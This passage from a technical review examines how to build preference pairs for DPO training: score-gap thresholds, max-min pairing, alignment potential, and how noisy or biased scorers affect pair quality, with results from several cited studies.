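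The source of the rejected responses also matters. If they are fresh, unselected samples from the model in training, the gradient of their log-probability averages to zero, because a model's probabilities always sum to one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that, for small β, DPO then closely resembles supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. With little contrast to learn from, the model depends on the quality of the chosen responses. The gradient does not average to zero in this way when the rejected responses come from a weaker model, as in delta learning, or from the bottom of a scored pool.

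The benefit can disappear when chosen and rejected responses come from different sources. When He and colleagues took every chosen response from other models and every rejected one from Tülu itself, the average on three benchmarks was 15.88, below Tülu's 16.87 before training. The reverse arrangement gave 23.37, and a mixture of sources on both sides gave 29.39. They suspect that the model learned to recognise the source. The previous experiment also paired other models' responses with the trained model's own, but performance did not collapse, perhaps because the model kept generating new rejected responses as it changed.

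A pool sampled entirely from the trained model avoids this shortcut, and its mean score gives a rough estimate of the model's level on that prompt. In the example pool the mean is 6.1, and only three of the 14 pairs that meet the gap threshold have a chosen response below the mean. The rejected response in all three is the one scored 2.0, so dropping these pairs would also make that response appear less often. Dropping pairs this way would not help with prompts where the whole pool is poor, which need a minimum score that applies across prompts.

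## Score gap against number of pairs

A stricter filter leaves fewer pairs to train on. A developer with a fixed pool of scored responses therefore has to trade wider score gaps against a larger dataset, and few experiments show clearly which matters more.

### Why the two are hard to separate

If each prompt has eight responses with normally distributed scores, raising the gap threshold from one standard deviation to three cuts the expected number of pairs per prompt from 13.4 to 0.95, by the pair-count formula given earlier. The mean gap of the remaining pairs rises from 1.8 to 3.5 standard deviations. If training makes one pass over each dataset, the model trained on the wider gaps also gets about a fourteenth as many updates.

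A stricter threshold also drops more prompts. When several models wrote the responses, it changes which models' responses appear in the pairs, because the widest score gaps tend to be between a strong model's response and a weak model's.

An experiment can keep the number of pairs fixed by comparing the filtered dataset with a random subset of the full one. This measures how useful wide-gap pairs are compared with narrow-gap ones. It doesn't show whether to discard the narrow-gap pairs, because they may still add something to the rest. Testing that requires comparing the filtered dataset with the full one, which usually changes the number of updates too. Repeating the filtered dataset until the updates match would fix this, but the model would then see each pair many times.

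### The Direct Nash Optimization sweep

Tsai and colleagues tested five gap thresholds on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using Direct Nash Optimization, their iterative form of DPO. In each of three rounds, the model writes several responses to each of about 21,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4o rates these responses and one of its own from 0 to 6, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. The win rates are against GPT-4o, which is also the judge.

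| Minimum gap | Pairs | Mean rating, chosen / rejected | Pairs with both responses from the trained model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 / 3.70 | 53% | 36.60 | 41.23 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 / 3.39 | 46% | 37.72 | 42.92 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 / 2.01 | 35% | 38.99 | 43.54 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 / 1.42 | 28% | 37.38 | 40.98 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 / 0.92 | 14% | 38.13 | 41.93 |

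The number of pairs fell by a factor of 82, while the length-controlled win rate varied by no more than 2.4 points. A minimum gap of 3 had the highest win rates, but each raw win rate has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so the sweep can't rank the five thresholds. It also doesn't show that they are equally good, since a real difference of 4 points could easily go undetected.

All five runs beat the untrained model, which scored 31.71%. At a minimum gap of 5, one pass over the data in batches of 32 takes 57 updates. If the sweep made a single pass, as the main runs did, the win rate rose by 6.4 points after those 57 updates. That is a large gain for so few updates, so part of it may have another cause that all five runs share.

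The share of responses written by GPT-4o changed with the threshold. GPT-4o wrote the chosen response in about 30% of pairs at the two lowest thresholds and in 35% to 38% at the higher ones. It wrote the rejected response in 17% of pairs at a minimum gap of 1 and in 51% at a minimum gap of 5. The prompts for which GPT-4o's response was rejected at a minimum gap of 5 must be unusual, because GPT-4o rated its own responses above 4 on average in every round of the main Llama run. The trained models' answers became shorter as the threshold rose, from an average of 2,978 characters to 2,542.

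The sweep has other limits. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once and included no run without a filter, although they note that the original paper on the method found filtering better than training on every pair. They capped training at 2,000 steps per round, or 64,000 pairs, which may have shortened the run with the lowest threshold. They also used separate scripts for their other ablations, where a run with a minimum gap of 2 scored 43.90%, 6.2 points higher than the sweep's run with the same gap. Incidental differences between the two sets of scripts, or chance, therefore affected the score more than the threshold did.

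Throughout the sweep, the chosen responses had an average rating of 5.8 to 6.0, so the thresholds mainly selected worse rejected responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that rejected responses have less influence than chosen ones, which may be why the results varied so little.

Another of their tests varied little besides the number of pairs. Sampling one, three, five or seven responses per prompt gave 6,733, 28,346, 68,524 and 68,819 pairs, and the difference between the mean chosen and rejected ratings stayed between 2.4 and 2.5 points. The length-controlled win rates were 44.90%, 45.96%, 43.90% and 44.15%, so a tenfold increase in pairs from the same prompts made no visible difference.

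### Wide, moderate and narrow gaps at equal size

He et al. compared similarly sized groups of pairs with gaps of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more on their scale from 0 to 9. With their standard setup of 30,000 pairs, one pass and batches of 16, each group provides about 1,875 updates. The moderate gaps of 2 or 3 did best, and the next table shows their lead in points.

| Benchmark | Lead over gaps of 1 | Lead over gaps of 4 or more |
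|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 1.29 | 5.42 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 3.35 | 7.42 |
| ArenaHard | 0.2 | 11.8 |

Moderate gaps also worked best with a different scorer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. He and colleagues suggest that pairs with narrow gaps are too noisy, and that pairs with wide gaps are so easy to tell apart that the model overfits. The harm from narrow gaps is small in their data and practically absent on ArenaHard.

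The poor result for wide gaps is much clearer, but it may have more to do with which model generated the rejected responses than with the gap itself. The responses came from 17 models. Sixteen had average scores between 5.45 and 7.13, while the small model Phi-3-mini averaged 3.59. Phi-3-mini probably generated a large share of the rejected responses in the group with the widest gaps, so the trained model may simply have learned to recognise that model's responses.

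The prompts may also have contributed. In a separate test, He and colleagues measured how much the scores for each prompt varied across five responses from different models. Prompts with little variation made better training data than those with more, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on ArenaHard. A gap threshold favours prompts with more variation. Even the preference for moderate gaps added little to their final recipe, raising the average on five benchmarks from 42.15 to 42.60 in the dataset they built in stages.

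In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that wider score gaps gave better results. They divided UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by score gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Both AlpacaEval 2 win rates rose steadily from the narrowest group to the widest, and the training loss fell faster with wide gaps. Because the samples were the same size, each run should have had the same number of updates.

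This result conflicts less with He and colleagues' than it first seems to. About half of the UltraFeedback pairs have a gap below 1, so the gaps in the widest third need not be extreme, and that third may correspond better to their moderate group than to their widest.

The image experiment in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* also compared pairing rules using equal numbers of pairs, because each rule takes one pair from every four images. Training on the pairs with the widest gap in score, as measured by the reward model ImageReward, worked better than training on those with the narrowest. The paper shows this result only as a training curve and doesn't give the number of prompts or updates. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of four normally distributed scores is 2.1 standard deviations, so the experiment doesn't test the very wide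 gaps that large pools produce.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, selected pairs from the datasets that Meng and colleagues had built by max-min pairing. They report that training on the 40% of pairs with the widest score gaps, about 24,000 pairs, gave better models than training on a random 40%. The model in training wrote all the responses in each dataset, so a wide gap could not simply mean that a weaker model had written the lower-scored response.

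### Whether to discard the rest

In the image experiment, training on all six pairs per prompt did worse than training on only the pair with the largest score gap. The paper explains this with four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. In three of the six pairs, the scores differ by 0.05 or less. At the start of training, the six pairs give the images net weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3, so training pushes the second image up and the fourth down, although the two are almost equally poor.

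The paper's own method keeps every image but weights it by its standardised score, its distance from the group's mean in standard deviations. The four weights are then 1.73, −0.50, −0.59 and −0.64. In the same experiment, this method did better than DPO on the widest-gap pairs. Near-ties may therefore be harmful mainly because DPO gives them the same weight as clear differences, whereas a loss that accounts for the gap can use all the data.

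*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the most drastic filter. It reports that DPO on 10% of UltraFeedback, about 6,000 pairs, beat DPO on the full dataset by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 across several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. In iterative DPO, training on a quarter of the pairs gave an improvement of about 3%, and the best model had a length-controlled win rate of 54.99%.

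Deng and colleagues base their argument for wide gaps on errors in the rewards used to label pairs. Suppose the true reward difference for a pair is 2, and an error adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The chosen response wins with probability σ(4) = 0.98 or σ(0) = 0.50, which averages to 0.74. A model fitted to that average learns a difference of only 1.05. They call this effect parameter shrinkage. Selecting pairs with a wide observed gap counteracts the shrinkage because those pairs are more likely to contain an error that favours the chosen response, which inflates the estimate.

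The same regression to the mean makes a wide gap overstate the true difference, but here the overstatement is desirable. The argument fits labels drawn at random better than labels that always follow the score, where shrinkage can come only from contradictory labels on similar pairs. Deng and colleagues themselves call for regularisation or early stopping when a model can separate every pair.

They also don't rely on one scorer's gap. They first train a small model with DPO on a random sample of the data, and then compute two margins for every pair, one from an external reward model and one from the small model's implicit rewards. They clip each margin to a fixed range and rescale it to a number between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the label is correct. The two probabilities p₁ and p₂ combine as

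$$p = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Combining two probabilities of 0.9 gives 0.99, while combining 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5. The formula assumes that the two sources err independently. In UltraFeedback the two margins correlated only weakly, and many pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external one. The selected 10% therefore contains pairs on which both sources agree, and this agreement may matter as much as the size of the gap. If the number of passes over the data was the same, the smaller dataset also meant a tenth as many updates, so some of the benefit could come from shorter training.

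In other experiments, win rates were higher with more pairs. When Huang and colleagues doubled a dataset from 10,000 to 20,000 ordinary pairs, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO rose from 29.80% to 42.67%. In the RS-DPO experiments, the loosest gap threshold produced the most pairs and the highest win rate.

The source of the extra pairs probably matters. The second 10,000 pairs came with new prompts and new responses. The extra pairs in the image experiment only recombined the same four images, and the larger datasets in Tsai and colleagues' test of sample numbers came from the same prompts. This would explain why only the doubling clearly helped, but not why Deng and colleagues gained by dropping most of their prompts.

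### Training on small gaps differently

Pang and colleagues object to discarding narrow-gap pairs. They argue that the trouble lies in DPO, which can lower the probability of both responses when the two are very similar. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO only on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, in order from the widest gap to the narrowest. It then uses the other 7,387 pairs for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones. The loss for a pair is therefore

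$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(z_\theta) & \text{if the score gap is at least } \tau\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) & \text{if it is smaller}\end{cases}$$

where T is the number of tokens in the chosen response and τ is the threshold. The next table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The judge was GPT-4.1, so the win rates are not comparable with those of other studies.

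| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | ArenaHard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73 | 10.19 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| MixDPO, τ = 0.5 | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
| MixDPO, τ = 1 | 6.48 | 25.47 | – | – |
| MixDPO, τ = 1.5 | 3.80 | 2.61 | – | – |

MixDPO improved both AlpacaEval 2 win rates but lost 3.8 points on ArenaHard. Its raw win rate is far above its length-controlled one, which suggests that its answers are long. With Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 5.14% to 7.67%, and the ArenaHard score barely changed.

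Pang and colleagues also tried stopping after the DPO stage, which amounts to discarding the narrow-gap pairs. Adding the fine-tuning stage notably raised the length-controlled win rate but left the raw win rate about the same, so the large gain in the raw win rate must come mostly from the DPO stage, which used sorted and filtered pairs. The fine-tuning stage shows that the chosen responses in narrow-gap pairs can be useful, but chosen responses from wide-gap pairs might have worked just as well.

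Higher thresholds can move too many pairs out of DPO. At τ = 1.5, about half of the dataset goes to fine-tuning, and the model scores no better on AlpacaEval 2 than before preference training. Either the pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 are useful as comparisons, or a long final stage of fine-tuning undoes what the model learned from DPO.

### Alignment potential

The score gap is the same whether or not a model has already learned to tell two responses apart. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract the margin that the model already has:

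$$M_{AP} = \big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big| - \big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|$$

Here r is the scorer's reward, r̂_θ is the model's implicit reward, and M_AP is called the alignment potential. This measure follows from the theory behind DPO, in which the implicit margin of an optimal model equals the true difference in reward. The model therefore still has a lot to learn from a pair with a wide score gap and a small implicit margin.

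DPO's implicit margin starts at zero for every pair, so Huang and colleagues use SimPO's version, which multiplies β by the average log-probability per token. Developers have to tune β to put the scorer's and the model's numbers on a common scale. With β near zero, the measure ranks pairs by score gap alone, and with a very large β it ranks them by how little the model separates them.

The absolute values protect against some reward model errors. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. The signed difference would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, making this mislabelled pair a top choice. The alignment potential is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Among the top 10% of pairs, GPT-4's judgements matched the labels notably more often when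 pairs were selected by alignment potential than by signed difference. But alignment potential also gives low scores to pairs where the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, which most need correcting.

Huang and colleagues used SimPO to train a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based model on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential. These models beat models trained on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points of length-controlled win rate, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on ArenaHard. Selecting pairs by alignment potential also did better than selecting them by score gap alone.

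A later experiment included both DPO and SimPO, and each run added 10,000 pairs to an initial 10,000. For the selected pairs, the language model rewrote existing prompts into new ones and answered them. Huang and colleagues then kept the best 10,000 pairs by each measure. The figures are length-controlled win rates in percent.

| Added pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
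|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.80 | 28.45 | 54.00 | 56.90 |
| Ordinary pairs from more UltraFeedback prompts | 42.67 | 35.75 | 62.56 | 66.43 |
| Widest score gaps | 39.97 | 41.12 | 63.32 | 66.78 |
| Highest alignment potential | 42.82 | 43.76 | 63.88 | 66.85 |

Alignment potential is best in every column, but with DPO its lead over ordinary pairs is only 0.15 points for Llama and 1.3 for Gemma. For Llama with DPO, choosing the widest gaps was worse than not selecting. With the number of pairs fixed at 20,000, selection seems to matter much less for DPO than doubling the dataset did. Selection has a large benefit only for Llama with SimPO.

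In another test, Gemma trained on 30,000 selected pairs scored 2.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 points higher on ArenaHard than Gemma trained on the full UltraFeedback set of about 60,000. The selected pairs included newly generated prompts, so the result doesn't show that training on half of a given dataset is better than training on all of it.

Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest mismatch between true and implicit margins takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof assumes exact rewards, a separate parameter for every response and an ideal step size for each pair. The choice of pairs can also change after every update, unlike in ordinary filtering.

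### Dividing the gap by the difference in text

Two responses usually differ in many ways unrelated to quality, such as their opening words, layout or choice of examples. DPO trains on all these differences. The distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) accounts for this by dividing the score gap by a measure of how different the two texts are.

Suppose one pair of responses has a score gap of 3 points and differs in 20% of its words, while another has a gap of 4 and differs in 80%. Dividing the gap by the share of differing words gives 15 for the first pair and 5 for the second, so the first ranks higher despite its smaller gap. Its few differences are more likely to be the reason for the higher score, so it is clearer what the model should learn from them. Max-min pairing doesn't account for this overlap and may well choose two responses that have almost nothing in common.

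A ratio like this is sensitive to scoring errors when the texts are nearly identical. A gap of 0.5 between texts that differ in 2% of their words gives a ratio of 25, higher than either pair above, although the gap could easily be noise. Also requiring a minimum gap would exclude such pairs. The ratio conflicts somewhat with the experimental-design approach in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, which gives little value to near-identical responses. A small edit that corrects a wrong answer is useful if the model learns from the edit, but the shared text around it contributes little.

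### Pairs that contradict a reward model

All of these measures take the label as given, but an existing dataset may have labels from people or another scorer. A late-2025 audit of popular preference datasets found that the labels on 20% to 30% of pairs contradict a reward model's ordering. Those pairs have a negative score gap under that reward model, so even a threshold of zero would remove them.

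A contradiction doesn't show which side is wrong. Suppose the original labels come from a scorer that is exactly as reliable as the reward model, and that the two make independent errors. In the error model used earlier, their score differences for a random pair then have a correlation of λ, and they disagree with probability

$$P(\text{disagree}) = \frac{\arccos\lambda}{\pi}$$

If the original labels and the reward model disagree on 20% to 30% of pairs, this implies a reliability between 0.81 and 0.59. The original labels would then be wrong on 14% to 22% of all pairs. Where the two disagree, each would be wrong half the time.

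Dropping every contradicted pair would thus discard one correct label for each wrong one. But it would reduce the share of wrong labels among the remaining pairs from 14% to about 5% at the lower rate of disagreement, and from 22% to about 10% at the higher rate. Reversing the contradicted labels would not help, because they would then match the reward model's labels, which are equally unreliable. If the two sources share some of their errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct, and more wrong labels remain after filtering.

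## When the scores cannot be trusted

If scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the pair with the widest score gap in a pool is the least likely to have a wrong label. Real scorers may instead make an occasional huge error on a single response, or the same modest error on every prompt. Both kinds of error weaken the case for pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

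### Occasional large errors

A numerical example shows what heavy-tailed errors do to extreme scores. Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1. The scorer's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 95% of responses, but 5 for the remaining 5%, perhaps because their format confuses it. Bayes' rule then gives the average true quality at each score, with both measured from the mean:

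| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality | 0.79 | 1.52 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Chance that the error is of the large kind | 2% | 5% | 26% | 84% | 99% |

A higher score indicates a better response up to a score of about 3, but a response that scores 5 is barely better than average. The chance that a pool contains at least one large scoring error like this rises from 23% with five responses to 56% with 16 and almost 100% with 200.

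### One overrated response in a pool of eight

In this example, the scores from the earlier pool of eight (9.1, 7.8, 7.2, 6.5, 6.1, 5.4, 4.9 and 2.0) are the true quality of the responses. The scorer rates seven correctly but overrates the 4.9 response by 5 points, giving it 9.9.

| Rule | Pairs | Overrated response is chosen | Wrong labels | Mean true quality of chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
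| Max-min | 1 | 100% | 0% | 4.90 |
| Gap threshold of 2 | 16 | 38% | 31% | 6.66 |
| Score cut at 7 | 16 | 25% | 19% | 7.25 |
| Random, whole pool | up to 28 | 25% | 21% | 6.92 |

Max-min pairing produces no wrong label, because the 4.9 response really is better than the 2.0 response, but the prompt's only chosen response is now the second worst in the pool. The other rules produce some wrong labels, but they still use the 9.1 response as the chosen one in many pairs. If the scorer had overrated the 2.0 response instead, max-min pairing would have paired it with the 4.9 response and mislabelled the prompt's only pair. The score cut and random pairing would each have mislabelled a quarter of their pairs.

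Across a whole dataset, pool size matters most for max-min pairing. Suppose 2% of responses receive an error large enough to put them at the top of any pool. The chosen response in a max-min pair is then overrated 15% of the time with eight responses per pool and 73% of the time with 64. For a random pair, the figure is 4% whatever the pool size. Threshold pairing also gives about 4% if half of the ordinary responses pass the threshold, but 17% if only a tenth do, because overrated responses then make up a larger share of those that pass.

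The share of wrong labels depends on which responses the scorer overrates. If it overrates good and bad responses equally often, about 2% of labels are wrong both for random pairs and for max-min pairs from pools of eight. If it overrates only the very worst responses, such as text that exploits a weakness in a reward model, about 4% of the random labels and about 15% of the max-min labels are wrong.

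### Errors that every prompt shares

A scorer with a taste for long answers makes a smaller error on each response, but the error points the same way on every prompt. If the correlation between score and length within a pool is ρ, and both are normally distributed, the chosen response in a pair with a score gap of d standard deviations is the longer one with probability

$$P(\text{chosen is longer}\mid d)=\Phi\left(\frac{\rho\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

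If the correlation between length and score is ρ = 0.5, the chosen response is longer in 67% of random pairs. For highest-versus-lowest pairs, this rises to 83% at the typical score gap for five responses and 99% at the typical gap for 200. Length may partly reflect quality, but if the scorer overvalues it, selecting extremes makes the bias towards longer responses more consistent across pairs. DPO can then exaggerate that bias, as it did with section headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. Random pairing reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

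*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which outputs became more repetitive during training while their scores rose. The model reads the hidden state that a language model forms when it processes a text, and tries to reconstruct the text from it. To score a reconstruction, a second model answers questions using only the reconstruction, and a judge compares the answers with the original text. Over four rounds of DPO, one model's average score rose from 0.389 to 0.624. The share of highly repetitive reconstructions rose from 1.5% to 36.6%, and average length rose from 29 to 48 words. This happened even though Zhao and colleagues had excluded highly repetitive candidates from the chosen responses.

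### Pairs from an unreliable fact checker

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, show how a scorer that looks for errors can favour answers that say less. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise hospital stays. The model wrote eight candidate summaries for each prompt, and a verifier model checked each claim against the patient's records. The verifier was weak. Only 29% of its high-confidence error flags were correct, although that was well above the 8% of all claims that were unsupported.

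The score added up the verdicts on all of a summary's claims. Supported claims and sufficient coverage raised it, while errors and repetition lowered it. The two summaries in a pair could differ by at most six claims. The rejected summary had to have at least one high-confidence error flag, and the chosen one could have at most one.

They then compared this rule with three others on the same 1,513 prompts, training three models for each rule. In one, they removed the coverage controls and ranked summaries by their average verdict per claim, ignoring length and repetition. In a control, they paired summaries at random and also picked the preferred one at random, which tests the effect of training on arbitrary preferences. It does not test random pairing, where the scores would still decide which response in each pair is preferred.

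| Pairs | Difference in flagged errors within a pair | Extra claims in the chosen summary | Unsupported claims after training, same verifier | Unsupported claims after training, GPT-4o | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 4.28 | +0.13 | 1.3% | 7.4% | 0.018 |
| No limits on error flags | 4.30 | +0.37 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 0.008 |
| No coverage controls | 4.75 | −1.56 | 1.6% | 8.6% | 0.090 |
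| Random pairs and labels | 0.08 | −0.09 | 10.3% | 10.2% | 0.084 |

Dropping the coverage controls widened the verifier's gap but made the trained model worse by GPT-4o's count. Averaged by patient, the difference was 1.63 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 2.84. The chosen summaries contained fewer claims than the rejected ones, and the trained model repeated itself much more. The harm hardly showed in the scores of the verifier that had built the pairs, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem. The limits on error flags made little difference by GPT-4o's count.

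The complete rule worked well even though individual flags were unreliable, probably because each score combined verdicts on about 18 claims. In a separate blind comparison, two researchers judged the trained model's summaries more accurate 56 times and the untrained model's 18 times, with 26 ties or other answers.

### A direct comparison in medical images

Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, compared several pairing rules using a deliberately weak judge. They trained a model on two labelled chest X-rays to outline the heart, lungs and collarbones, then used DPO to improve it on unlabelled ones. They generated 32 candidate outlines for each image by varying the model's predictions and editing the results, for example by filling holes or shifting boundaries. The judge was another segmentation model, trained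 on three other labelled images. Each candidate's score was its overlap with the judge's own outline.

The next table defines the rules and gives the overlap between the trained model's outlines and the true regions. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area that either outline covers. The best-checkpoint figure comes from 50 test images. The late-training figure is an average over the last six epochs on 30 validation images. Each ± value is a standard deviation over three runs with different labelled images.

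| Rule | Chosen outline | Rejected outline | Best checkpoint | Late training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top against base | Highest score | The model's current prediction | 0.599 ± 0.006 | 0.503 ± 0.041 |
| Top against random | Highest score | A random lower-scoring one | 0.604 ± 0.002 | 0.565 ± 0.011 |
| Threshold | Highest score | The next one down that trails by a set margin | 0.604 ± 0.010 | 0.582 ± 0.014 |
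| Random | Any at random | A random lower-scoring one | 0.608 ± 0.019 | 0.594 ± 0.015 |

None of these rules is max-min pairing, and even the threshold rule always chooses the highest-scoring outline. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the top-scoring outline should be the chosen one. The random rule also differs from ordinary random pairing because it draws the chosen outline first, so poor outlines are chosen about as often as good ones.

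At the best checkpoint, all four rules improved on the starting model's 0.558, but the differences between them were too small to support a ranking. Late in training, random pairing led the top-against-base rule by 0.091, more than three standard errors, but led the threshold rule by only 0.012, about one standard error. The standard errors are themselves rough because each rule had only three runs.

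Kalisch and colleagues retested two of the rules with better judges, better starting models and a second dataset of heart MRI scans. In the table below, the last column gives the share of wrong labels under top-against-random pairing. The other result columns give the result for top-against-random pairing, then for random pairing.

| Images | Starting model | Judge | Best checkpoint | Late training | Wrong labels |
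|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Weak | Weak | 0.604 / 0.608 | 0.565 / 0.594 | 11% |
| Chest | Weak | Strong | 0.696 / 0.673 | 0.679 / 0.642 | 7% |
| Chest | Strong | Weak | 0.745 / 0.757 | 0.729 / 0.730 | 20% |
| Chest | Strong | Strong | 0.766 / 0.762 | 0.743 / 0.717 | 20% |
| Heart | Weak | Weak | 0.601 / 0.624 | 0.482 / 0.495 | 33% |
| Heart | Weak | Strong | 0.716 / 0.704 | 0.695 / 0.595 | 13% |
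| Heart | Strong | Weak | 0.701 / 0.707 | 0.645 / 0.568 | 30% |
| Heart | Strong | Strong | 0.741 / 0.732 | 0.720 / 0.619 | 11% |

At the best checkpoint, random pairing was slightly ahead in all four settings with a weak judge and slightly behind in all four with a strong one. Late in training, it was clearly worse with a strong judge. Its late results with a weak judge were mixed, as it led by 0.029 in the original setting but trailed by 0.077 on heart scans with the stronger starting model. The share of wrong labels did not predict its advantage, so a developer could not use that share alone to decide when to pair at random.

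Improving the judge helped far more than changing the pairing rule. With the weak starting model on chest images and top-against-random pairing, overlap at the best checkpoint rose from 0.604 to 0.696 when the judge had six labelled images instead of three. It reached 0.771 when the scores came from the true region.

Part of the late decline may come from the way DPO treats images. Kalisch and colleagues average log-probabilities over all pixels, and pixels where the two outlines agree cancel. The implicit margin is therefore

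$$z=\beta\,\frac{|R|}{|\Omega|}\,\Delta_R$$

where |R| is the number of pixels on which the outlines differ, |Ω| is the number of pixels in the image, and Δ_R is the average change in log-probability ratio over the differing pixels. A wrongly labelled pair has more influence if its outlines differ over a larger area. Dropping the factor |R|/|Ω| raised the late result to 0.619 with top-against-random pairing and 0.620 with random pairing. Once the loss had changed, the pairing rule no longer made a visible difference.

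These results apply only partly to language models. The judge scored outlines by their resemblance to its own, so the highest-scoring candidate tended to share the judge's mistakes, just as a language model used as a judge may favour its own style. But Kalisch and colleagues also drew new candidates from the current model throughout training, which let early mistakes affect later pairs. DPO on language models often makes one pass over a fixed set of pairs, and its log-probabilities do not contain the same factor for area. The experiment gives developers with a weak scorer a reason to test random pairing, but little evidence that it would improve their model.

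### A scorer that picks well can build poor pairs

Checking whether a scorer's top-ranked response is good is a weak test of its pairs, because the pairs also depend on the responses it ranks low. Two scorers can agree on the best of eight responses and rank the other seven in opposite orders. They would then select the same response but build different max-min pairs.

Cieślak and Łubiński found that this matters in the task mentioned earlier, which was to design feasible engines that meet a mass target. They scored designs as

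$$r_w = w\,s_F+s_M$$

where s_F is the feasibility score, s_M is the mass score and w is a weight. On validation data, w = 0.005 worked best for selecting one design from 16. They then built preference pairs from the four highest-ranked and four lowest-ranked of 16 designs per requirement, changing only the score between runs. A hard gate, which ranked designs by mass but put infeasible ones last, served as the comparison. In the table, each contrast is the average advantage of the chosen design, and the last column gives the success rate when the same gate picks one of 16 designs from the trained model.

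| Score | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Pairs shared with the gate | Success per attempt | Success when picking from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, w = 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 10% | 13.4% | 59.6% |
| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 100% | 31.1% | 75.8% |
| w = 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 21% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| w = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 15% | 31.2% | 77.0% |

The weight that was best for selection produced pairs that gave much information about mass but little about feasibility. A weight of 0.1 gave a better balance and matched the gate, although the two shared only 15% of their pairs. Different sets of pairs can therefore have much the same effect in training.

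However, balancing the contrasts does not work reliably. In a preregistered test, Cieślak and Łubiński had three language models design programs that analyse heart recordings within hardware limits. Compared with training on pairs from the gate, training on pairs from a weight chosen to balance the contrasts lowered success by 34 and 19 percentage points for two models and raised it by 12 points for the third. Only the 19-point deficit is informative, because the gate-trained versions of the other two models did no better than a single fixed program. In another test, on grade-school mathematics, the plain sum and the gate produced pairs with nearly the same signal, and the trained models succeeded on 64.7% and 64.2% of attempts, respectively.

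### How often scorers choose the same pair

A developer can compare the pairs from two scorers before training on either set. For two datasets P and Q of equal size, Cieślak and Łubiński prove that the DPO losses of any given model differ by at most

$$|L_P-L_Q|\le \beta R\,(1-\text{overlap})$$

where overlap is the share of pairs that the datasets have in common and R bounds the size of the difference in log-probability ratios. A high overlap means that the scorers set almost the same training task. A low overlap leaves the outcome open, as the engine results show.

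Zhao and colleagues measured this overlap for 14 scoring formulas on 30,000 texts with eight candidate reconstructions each. The formulas combined three rewards, for recovering a text's gist, its details, and its names and numbers. The researchers paired the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one, subject to a minimum score gap and some quality checks.

Raising the weight on names and numbers from 20% to 30% left 97.8% of the pairs unchanged. Scoring gist and detail together produced the same pair as scoring gist alone for 60.2% of texts, but the same pair as scoring names and numbers alone for only 14.2%. These figures count only texts for which both formulas produced a pair. Without the quality checks, two unrelated scores would produce the same ordered pair from eight candidates about 2% of the time.

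The 60.2% overlap was enough to produce similar models. After one round of DPO, the gist score rose from 0.254 to 0.363 with the gist reward alone and to 0.341 with gist and detail together. The detail scores were 0.422 and 0.417, respectively. Rewarding only names and numbers left both measures almost unchanged. Slightly adjusting a scoring formula is therefore unlikely to fix a poor scorer, but changing what the scorer measures can change most of the dataset.

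### Estimating reliability before choosing a rule

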